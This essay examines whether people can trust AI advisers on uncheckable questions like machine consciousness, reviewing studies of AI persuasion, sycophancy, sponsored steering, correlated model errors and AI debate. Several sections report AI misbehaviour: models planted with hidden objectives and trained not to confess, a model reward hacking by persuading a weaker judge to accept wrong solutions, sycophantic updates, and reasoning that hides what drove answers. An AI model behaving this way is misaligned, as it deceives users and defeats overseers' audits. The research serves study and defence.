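The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Arguments against a theory also made people much less willing to post publicly in support of it, while arguments in favour had little effect on what they would post.

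Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made a larger difference. It then raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points when promoting them, but still lowered belief by 11.0 when arguing against them. The increase was small partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really promote it and often argued against it. A later model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theories even when the researchers asked it to support them and allowed it to invent evidence. Three other leading models mostly did as asked.

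So developers can build AIs that are more persuasive when they argue for the truth, at least about matters of fact. It is less clear that they could do this for questions about consciousness. An AI could argue for Carr's position or Dunn's without saying anything false, since both sides accept most of the same facts about brains and computers. Even in Costello and colleagues' experiment, the truthful AI persuaded some people of false theories by choosing which true facts to mention.

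### Fading effects and second opinions

Opinions also tend to drift back. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In their 2026 study, among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

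This is reassuring if an AI talks to a voter once, a year before an election. It would not help the managers, who might destroy the program the next morning. And someone who consults the same AI every week may hear its view again before the effect of the last conversation wears off.

AI persuasion is also limited in practice, because few people would talk about politics with a campaign's chatbot for ten minutes or more, as researchers paid the participants to do. But this does little to protect people who go to an AI for advice, since they choose to have the conversation and may want a long one. The debaters and canvassers were strangers who could communicate only in writing. A trusted friend or family doctor might be more persuasive, especially face to face.

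Another AI can undo some of the damage. Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI promoting a conspiracy theory had misled them, and a second conversation then corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before either conversation. The result supports the hope that rival AIs could keep one another honest by answering each other's arguments. However, the second AI was arguing from the facts, and participants knew that the first had deceived them. If two equally skilful AIs argued for Carr and for Dunn, the managers might agree with whichever spoke last.

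### Human experts were never completely safe

People have long been able to win arguments for reasons unrelated to the truth. Levy, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, argued in discussing climate change deniers that a smooth debater is not necessarily an expert.

People can buy a convincing manner. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that a witness's demeanour is an especially poor guide to expertise where there is a lucrative market for convincing demeanour. The sophists of ancient Greece taught persuasive speaking for a fee, and lawyers today have good reason to look for expert witnesses who will impress a jury.

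Still, a fluent manner is some evidence of knowledge in a human. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), notes that people who learn to talk like a physicist usually pick up some physics. A chatbot can learn the style without the substance, so readers lose this clue. They lose it even with a knowledgeable chatbot, which can write just as fluently for the side it has reason to think is wrong. The point therefore doesn't depend on Magnus's further claim that chatbots have no model of the world, which is hard to believe of systems that now prove major theorems.

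Able philosophers defend both Carr's view and Dunn's on the managers' question, so being convinced by either side is probably weak evidence. But human philosophers leave most listeners with some doubt about consciousness, which is appropriate on the present evidence. A much more persuasive AI could remove that doubt without having found the answer.

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI which side to take. An AI that argued only for conclusions it had good reason to accept would be a better adviser, and if the managers knew that it was honest and usually right, they should give its opinion a lot of weight. But they would then be relying on its honesty and judgment, which is what they had hoped to avoid by listening to its reasons. If it could make almost any conclusion convincing, they would learn little more from finding its argument convincing than from hearing its conclusion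 alone.

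## Can we see an AI's incentives as we see an expert's?

People who can't judge an argument often ask what the person making it stands to gain. The heart patient, for example, could ask about Boyd's fees from a valve maker. This takes no medical training, because most adults have a rough idea of how far money will tempt a surgeon, how much surgeons care about their standing with colleagues, and how few would risk disgrace for a small fee.

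Institutions help too. Disclosure rules make advisers reveal interests that clients would not otherwise discover, licensing boards can end a dishonest surgeon's career, and courts can order a careless one to pay damages. The managers might like to ask what could have skewed an AI's opinion about their conversational program and correct for it, as they would with a human expert's. If they can't, how much they lose depends on how well this works with humans.

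### Needless fillings

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after receiving it. For example, a patient who gets a filling usually can't tell whether the tooth needed one. Because the dentist both diagnoses the problem and sells the treatment, the dentist can sell unnecessary treatment without the patient noticing.

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent the same patient, with the same X-ray, to 180 Swiss dentists. The patient had a patch of early decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines it did not need a filling, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. Fifty of the 180 (28%) recommended needless treatment, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. These 50 dentists proposed between one and six fillings each, and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

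Gottschalk and colleagues found that each extra day's wait for an appointment lowered the chance of a dentist recommending needless treatment by more than a percentage point. Dentists with free time may be more tempted to overtreat, though it is also possible that poor dentists attract fewer patients. The usual safeguards did little. Telling the dentist that the X-ray had been sent to an online service for another diagnosis made no significant difference, and neither did the number of dentists nearby.

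Patients can protect themselves better when the relevant knowledge applies to everyone with the same complaint. Gottschalk and colleagues describe experiments in Chinese hospitals where test patients reported flu-like symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of them, but to only 39% of those who showed they knew about antibiotic misuse. A patient cannot use general knowledge like this to work out whether a particular tooth needs drilling.

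The researchers could count the needless recommendations only because they had the right answer from the guidelines and the four advisers. If someone asked 180 philosophers about the managers' program, nobody could count how many had let their interests mislead them.

### When advisers admit their interests

Disclosure looks like an easy remedy for conflicts of interest. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its stock a "buy" or "strong buy". Many analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies the analysts rated. American regulators responded largely with disclosure rules, and business channels began to require analysts to state their conflicts on air.

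Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosing advisers' incentives helps the people they advise. Advisers helped people estimate the value of jars of coins, and earned more when the estimates were too high. Even people who knew this generally discounted the advice too little. Disclosure also made the advice more biased. Cain and colleagues argue that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and feel less need for restraint once they have given a warning.

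Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with a secret interest says $24, and the listener guesses $23. If the adviser admits the interest and says $30, the warning makes the listener more sceptical, so they take off $5, but their guess of $25 is less accurate.

According to Cain's dissertation on these experiments, disclosure works only if listeners can estimate how much the interest has influenced the adviser and correct for it, and if the disclosure itself does no harm. This influence is hard to estimate even when the adviser is human. Advisers are more often biased unintentionally than deliberately, but people tend to think of bias as deliberate lying. Patients who accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general seldom believe that their own doctor is affected.

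Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when listeners learn how past advice turned out, or when they can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that many advisers in those experiments were plainly lying, and that the feedback or penalties caught them. Real conflicts of interest are seldom so clear. A doctor who has consulted for an opioid manufacturer, for example, may sincerely believe that a patient in pain needs opioids.

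Competition might also keep advisers honest, and Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that it can make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. But clients will leave an adviser over bad advice only if they find out it was bad. All these remedies therefore do little to restrain advisers on questions no one can check. If Carr owns shares in the company and says the program feels nothing, no later event will show that Carr was wrong, let alone that the shares were the reason.

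### What the developer wants

People are not very good at correcting for human experts' interests, although they usually know roughly what to look for. With an AI, they have to think about both the developer's commercial interests and the tendencies the model acquired in training.

The commercial interests behind an AI are partly public. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced advertisements for American adults on the free plan and the cheap "Go" plan, and OpenAI has since expanded the trial to other countries. The company labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers, and promises that they do not influence what ChatGPT says, though users can't easily check that promise. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes clearly labelled ads as the common pattern among AI assistants that carried advertising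 in May 2026.

An experiment shows what could happen if a company let advertisers influence an AI's answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. They had randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". People who used the search page, which put sponsored books near the top, chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, people who used it chose one 61.2% of the time.

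A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Disclosure had little effect, though it did not backfire as it had with the coin jars. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its purpose, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only about 15% noticed any bias. People in every group were about equally willing to give up their book for a dollar, so the steering did no obvious harm.

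Buyers who know that a company is promoting certain books at least know in which direction to correct for its bias. The managers don't know this, because a company's wish to attract and keep users doesn't clearly favour either Carr's theory of consciousness or Dunn's.

### What training leaves behind

A person who flatters you usually wants something, but a language model may do it because flattering answers scored slightly higher during training. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, and developers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Repeated many times, this process can produce tendencies that nobody chose, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

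OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including adding a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests, and the users who tried it early had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

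A company that wants satisfied customers will be tempted to reward whatever satisfies them, so commercial interest probably played some part. But OpenAI had the same interests a month earlier, when the model was less sycophantic, so an outsider couldn't have predicted the change from those interests. Even OpenAI, with its records and specialists, did not recognise the problem until after the release.

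Later models have improved in some respects. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on SpiralBench, a test that uses long simulated conversations. But in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found plenty of sycophancy in a newer small model, GPT-5.4-mini, when they compared its ordinary behaviour with its behaviour under different instructions.

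| Instructions to the model | Agrees with the user's stated view | Correct after repeated pressure from the user | Tells both sides of a quarrel they are not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Please the user | 89.5% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first column of figures comes from two-answer questions about language research, where a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with it about half the time. On two other sets of questions, one based on the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, the model without instructions also agreed with users well over half the time. If a manager mentioned preferring Dunn's theory, such a model would probably agree, and it might have agreed just as readily if the manager had preferred Carr's.

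In a study of 200 people who discussed policy questions with the model, participants rated the accurate version 3.73 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average, compared with 4.26 for the model without instructions. The researchers had also told the accurate version to be direct and to skip unnecessary praise, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Either way, how much users trust a model is a poor guide to how far it resists telling them what they want to hear.

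Sycophancy may do less damage than these figures suggest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. The conversations still brought participants' choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot's bias to push them further apart.

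Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot also told people things they had not considered. It made them somewhat more accurate on tasks with a right answer. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, its moderating effect largely disappeared, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. A comparison with 54 other models showed no clear upward trend in sycophancy over time.

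This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots simply harden people's opinions, but it is less reassuring about questions no one can check. The chatbot raised people's confidence in their decisions about as much when the right choice depended on their own preferences as when there was a correct answer. So the managers might be more confident about consciousness after such a conversation, whether or not they had better reasons.

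### Asking thousands of times

A defender of AI can point out that researchers discovered these faults by running tests on a model that nobody can run on a person. Gottschalk and colleagues sent their patient to each dentist only once. If the patient had returned to the same dentist every day, in different clothes and with a different story, the dentist would have noticed. A model need not remember earlier conversations, so researchers can ask it the same question ten thousand times and change one detail each time, such as who is asking, what answer that person hopes for, or who would profit from the answer.

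This method can reveal a bias even when nobody knows the right answer. Naveed and Fain gave the model 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side. They did not need to know who was to blame, because a model that clears both storytellers is probably responding to who is asking.

Users can sometimes counteract a bias as well. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told models that they were working for a travel site with sponsors, and had a simulated customer ask for a flight. Ten models with publicly available weights recommended a sponsored flight, which cost about twice as much as the alternative, in 46.9% of trials. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%. The managers could ask for a table of Carr's and Dunn's arguments, and it might help them, but no column in it would settle the matter as easily as comparing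 two prices does for a traveller.

But consistent answers can still be biased. If training gave a model a slight preference for Dunn's theory in every conversation, researchers could trace it only by examining the model itself or how its developer trained it.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find a motive deliberately planted in an AI model. They trained the model to seek high scores from the automated judges that developers use in training, even when this made its answers worse for users. For example, the model had learned that these judges supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. It also learned not to reveal what it was doing.

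Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is encouraging for the defender, because nobody can search a surgeon's brain or read everything that shaped the surgeon's character. But most people who use an AI can only talk to it, as the fourth team did.

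Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users, in 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to complete.

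Tools for looking inside the models helped less than this, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator struggled most with models that had learned their behaviour from examples and had gone through the stronger training against confession. By questioning alone, it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It found a habit of deferring to users in only 17, although this is a form of sycophancy, one of the tendencies that matter most in an adviser.

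These rates probably understate what the best investigators could do. The investigator in the experiment was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model on a limited budget, and a team of specialists with a stronger model would surely find more. On the other hand, ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues knew that every model had something to find. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know whether there is anything to find, or when to stop looking.

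In late 2026, auditors could often find a tendency that someone had planted in a model, but they could not show that a model had no hidden ones. Monitoring a model while people use it also has limits, because its visible reasoning may leave out what led to its answer.

### Asking a model about models

Suppose the managers rent their conversational program from an AI developer, and before switching it off they ask the developer's newest model whether such models deserve moral consideration. They would be cautious about a human consultant paid by the developer, and they might at first be cautious about the model too.

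It is hard to say which answer would suit the developer. Saying that models don't deserve moral consideration looks convenient, because if they do, the company may have to limit how it copies, retrains and deletes them. But saying that they do might please customers who have grown fond of their chatbots. The model might also have a stake in the answer, but only if it has interests, which is part of what the managers want to know.

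Training could have shaped the answer without anyone intending to mislead the managers. SpiralBench, the test on which GPT-5 improved, includes conversations about AI consciousness. It scores models on how often they claim to be conscious, and on whether they reinforce delusions or give harmful advice. Such claims are worth measuring because they might feed an unstable person's delusions. But if a developer trained a model to make fewer of them, the model would probably learn to deny being conscious whether or not it was.

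The managers could then test the answer by asking the question a thousand times. In some conversations they could pose as campaigners for AI rights, and in others as accountants who want to save money. They could also describe a model of the same design and say that a rival company had built it. They would have good reason to discount the answer if it changed with the questioner's hopes, or if it was more sympathetic to the rival's model than to the developer's own.

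If the answer never changed, they could rule out those biases, but not a habit that the developer had trained into the model for every conversation. To check for that, they would need to see the training records, as three of Marks and colleagues' teams did, and ask whether the developer had rewarded particular answers on this subject. Disclosing this would be more useful than labelling an advertisement.

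Suppose the records showed that the developer had rewarded the model for denying that it has feelings. The managers should then ignore its denials, but they should not conclude that it has feelings, because the same training could have produced the same denials in a model that felt nothing. The patient in Gottschalk and colleagues' study also got biased advice, but could find out from the four reference dentists that the tooth needed no filling.

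## What do independent experts who disagree in public add?

A patient who doubts one dentist can ask another. The managers could likewise ask several philosophers, or AIs from several rival companies, whether their conversational program is conscious. Agreement would probably make the managers more confident, but whether it should depends on how the advisers came to agree.

### When a second opinion is evidence

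Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that intellectually they are "merely his clones". Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking any number of followers, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible for coming from four people if all four heard it from the same neighbour.

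Goldman makes the point precise with likelihood ratios. Suppose Dunn says the program is conscious, and another philosopher, Evans, agrees. To find the likelihood ratio for the two of them together, we multiply Dunn's ratio by Evans's:

- Dunn's ratio is the chance that Dunn says so if it is true, divided by the chance that Dunn says so if it is false.
- Evans's ratio is the chance that Evans agrees with Dunn if it is true, divided by the chance that Evans agrees with Dunn if it is false.

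If Evans always copies Dunn, Evans has a 100% chance of agreeing with Dunn whether the claim is true or false, so Evans's ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Evans goes along with Dunn 80% of the time, provided Evans does so just as often when Dunn is wrong as when Dunn is right. Evans's agreement is evidence for the claim only if Evans is more likely to agree with Dunn when the claim is true than when it is false.

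Suppose each source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and you start from even odds. One source's answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which raises your confidence in that answer from 50% to 70%. Each further independent source that gives the same answer multiplies the odds by about 2.3 again.

Suppose the second source copies the first 60% of the time and otherwise judges independently. It will agree with a correct answer 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7) and with a wrong one 72% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), a ratio of only 1.22.

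| Sources that agree | Combined likelihood ratio | Your confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3 | 70% |
| Two independent | 5.4 | 84% |
| Three independent | 12.7 | 93% |
| Any number of exact copies | 2.3 | 70% |
| Two, where one copies the other 60% of the time | 2.9 | 74% |

Agreement between independent sources multiplies the evidence each one provides, so it helps only if the sources are somewhat reliable to begin with. If philosophers did no better than chance on consciousness, each would have a ratio of 1, and the managers would learn nothing from a hundred independent philosophers agreeing.

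Experts can read one another's work and still be partly independent. Goldman describes an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, thinks of objections the colleague missed, and agrees only after finding that the objections fail. This expert might have caught a mistake if there had been one. Goldman also concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one. In the example above, two independent sources who say yes should count for more than a guru and a thousand clones who say no.

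In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. He accepts that this is often a bad idea, but denies that an opinion must be worthless if it isn't independent. He thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption.

Some cases support Coady. Suppose fifty nurses repeat what one surgeon says about heart valves. They add no opinions of their own about valves, but they have watched many surgeons at work and chose to trust this one. If you didn't already know how good the surgeon was, the number of nurses would be evidence that the surgeon is reliable, and so that the advice is right. The number of people who follow Dunn is weaker evidence, because Dunn has no track record on consciousness for them to judge by.

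Coady also finds an important truth behind Goldman's principle in economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another, and each sensibly copies those before them. If two diners pick the same restaurant, a third may follow them despite having heard that the place next door is better, and so may everyone after that. The restaurant could fill with a hundred people because of what two of them knew.

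### What public argument adds

When experts argue in public, outsiders learn from what the experts say to one another, as well as from counting how many answer yes or no.

Suppose Carr publishes an argument that only living bodies can be conscious, assuming that feelings exist to help an organism stay alive. Dunn has good reason to look for the weakest premise and attack it in print, and might reply that even if feelings evolved for that purpose, something that doesn't need to stay alive could still have them. The managers may not be able to tell who is right, but they now know which premise the argument depends on and can ask Carr about it. If neither Carr nor Carr's allies have answered after ten years, the managers have some reason to doubt the argument.

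Public argument can also make later agreement more valuable. If philosophers who would have gained by refuting Dunn looked for mistakes and were convinced, each has done what Goldman asks of a partly independent expert.

Even when nobody wins the argument, public disagreement shows outsiders that a question is unsettled. Managers who had read only Carr might have switched the program off without realising that able philosophers think such programs can be conscious. Disagreement is also a sign that many of the experts are wrong, but the managers are better off knowing that than hearing from only one confident expert.

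If Carr misrepresents Dunn's theory in a journal, Dunn can write a reply. But conversations with an AI are mostly private, so if an AI misrepresents the theory to the managers, Dunn will probably never find out, even if the AI has told a hundred thousand other people the same thing. Those people may then find their agreement reassuring, though they all got their opinion from one source.

An update to a model also changes every copy at once. When OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, the advice changed for everyone who used that model. But if one philosopher starts flattering clients, the others carry on as before. If Carr and Dunn both start using the same AI to check their arguments, they will lose some of their independence, possibly without the managers knowing.

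### How alike AI models are

The managers could try to solve this by asking models from several companies. Whether that helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice tests to measure how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong. On one test, taken by 71 models, each question had three wrong options. Two models choosing among those at random would have matched a third of the time, but actual pairs matched 60% of the time on average. On a harder test, taken by 349 models, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

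Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, using a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers.

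This matters when one AI checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a larger Meta model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

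More recent models show the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model (90.5%), although for 98.4% of them at least one model had the right answer. By comparison, if 15 fully independent sources were each right only 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

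Some of the shared mistakes may have innocent explanations. The official answer to a test question is sometimes wrong. People might also fall for the same tempting options as the AIs, but Kim and colleagues did not test this. Still, it would be rash to treat five AIs that agree as five independent witnesses.

On questions without official answers, researchers can only measure whether models answer alike. The leading models that Machidon and colleagues tested agreed with one another on moral verdicts 91% of the time, only slightly more often than they agreed with the human majority. But the models' reasons were much more similar to one another than people's reasons were.

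In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five families of models labelled the ethical theory behind each of their moral judgments. At least 75% of the labels were utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules). Virtue ethics was a minority label, though philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured it slightly more than either of those theories. The mix of labels varied between models, and a label is weak evidence of what produced a judgment.

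The best-known study of open-ended questions, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), is about creative writing. It asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most responses compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Over 100 different requests, the average similarity in meaning between two models' responses was 71% to 82%, while responses to unrelated requests usually score 10% to 20%.

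Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request tend to get high similarity scores even when they express different ideas, and Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. But Schaeffer and colleagues still found more similarity than this could explain. When they tried the request on 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Kim and colleagues mention a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' creative responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

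Philosophers often discover that a popular view is wrong because someone thinks of an objection nobody else had considered. If every AI starts from the same few ideas, asking more of them may not turn up such an objection.

### Philosophers copy one another too

A defender of AI can reply that human experts are not very independent either. Goldman says that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third expert, even if they never influence each other. Philosophers share teachers, read the same journals and follow fashions. Many of the best philosophers were once logical positivists, for example.

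This is a fair reply, and it means that agreement among philosophers is also weaker evidence than a headcount suggests. But philosophers disagree about consciousness despite their shared training, so they clearly don't copy one another's conclusions as the guru's followers do. They may still share assumptions that none of them has noticed.

Another reply is that laypeople can't tell how independent their experts are. As Levy argues, only insiders know how much the scientists in a field should rely on one another. He also cites an argument that laypeople who expect scientists to think entirely for themselves may mistake normal cooperation for fraud. The managers would be no better at judging whether Dunn and Evans had relied on each other too much.

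AI has an advantage over human experts here, because researchers can measure how independent models are. They could not get 349 philosophers to answer the 12,032 questions in Kim and colleagues' harder test. The results so far are discouraging, but the same measurements would show whether developers had made their models less alike.

Developers might find it difficult to build models that make different mistakes. Amber Ross hoped to compare models with different architectures and training data, but Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share mistakes even when their architectures differ. Goel and colleagues' preliminary results also suggest that a new architecture may not be enough. Training models on very different writings might help more, though it could make them less accurate. People could then choose among the models by their records on checkable questions, if success on those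 carries over to questions no one can check.

It would be easier to have one model play many experts. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model answered as a range of imaginary physicists and philosophers of science. Their average agreement with 30 philosophical statements differed from that of the real physicists and philosophers by only about 8% to 9%. The imitation is impressive, but the imaginary experts aren't independent, because all their ideas come from the same model.

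### Making AIs debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human or a weaker AI, who decides which answer is right. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. If so, people could judge debates between AIs that know much more than they do.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19 that scientists had already checked. Their 68 participants, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about the disease, judged each claim before and after hearing from GPT-4o. When two copies of the model debated, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single copy argued for an answer that the researchers had picked at random, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Only about half of the people who began with the right answer kept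 it after hearing the single copy argue for the wrong one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who talked to a single adviser. The debate group happened to start out less accurate, so chance may explain part of its gain.

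Carro and colleagues also combined people's separate judgments into votes weighted by confidence. After a debate, these votes were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before it. When people instead discussed the question after reading the debate, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). This fits Goldman's argument, because discussion lets people copy one another instead of judging separately.

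In both experiments, the debaters were copies of one model, and the researchers told each copy which side to take. The debaters' conclusions were therefore not evidence, so people must have learned from the arguments. This means that even copies of one model can provide some of the benefits of public disagreement, by attacking each other's weak premises and pointing out unanswered objections. But they can't raise objections that the model can't generate.

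AI judges benefited less consistently. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers also formed panels of seven AI judges and gave some of them false beliefs about the topic beforehand. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel contained different models, but not when all seven were copies of one model. Among the copies, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In the mixed panels, the reverse was true. This is some of the best evidence that building AIs to differ would be worthwhile.

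In most of these experiments, the single adviser had to argue for whatever answer it was given, which may make debate look better than it is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the adviser defend its own solution to a coding or logic problem, then added a critic who could agree or disagree. The critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure of how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

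Developers can also use debate during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems by rewarding solutions that a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted. The Gemini model soon learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong solutions. When the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early trials it had won almost every time by writing at length.

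### Debates without an answer key

Researchers could calculate these accuracy figures only because they knew the answers. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for that reason, although they hope debate will be most useful where nobody has the answers. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their results would carry over to questions that are harder to verify. The judges in their experiment could check a critic's claim by working through the code, but the managers have no comparable way to check a claim about what consciousness requires.

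Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on 145 moral and other contested questions, so they could not measure how often the judge, a smaller AI, was right. They first recorded which answer each model favoured, then described a judge who would probably disagree with it and let it choose a side. The models tended to choose the side the judge was likely to favour. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

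Models were also more persuasive when they argued for the answer they favoured. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But if training left all the leading models believing that programs like the managers' feel nothing, the AI arguing for that side would tend to win, whether or not the belief was true.

A debate with assigned sides also gives the managers no warning that a question is still open, because two AIs told to disagree will do so about anything, even whether the earth is round. The managers can infer that the question is open from Carr and Dunn's dispute, because each has read the other's arguments and found them unconvincing.

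## Can success on checkable questions earn an AI trust on uncheckable ones?

Neither Carr nor Dunn has a track record on consciousness, and an AI can't have one either. But an AI can answer far more checkable questions than a philosopher could in a lifetime, and someone who favors deferring to it can argue that if it is right about so much else, it is probably right about consciousness too. This is the strongest positive argument for deferring to AI, but it depends on whether success on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones.

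### The record in mathematics

3SUM is the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method students learn takes time proportional to the square of the list's length, so doubling the list quadruples the time. Decades of research had produced only slight improvements, and specialists had adopted the hypothesis that no method could bring the exponent noticeably below 2.

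Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent is 1.9992, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent alone would save only about 1% of the time, but the hypothesis had ruled out any saving of this kind.

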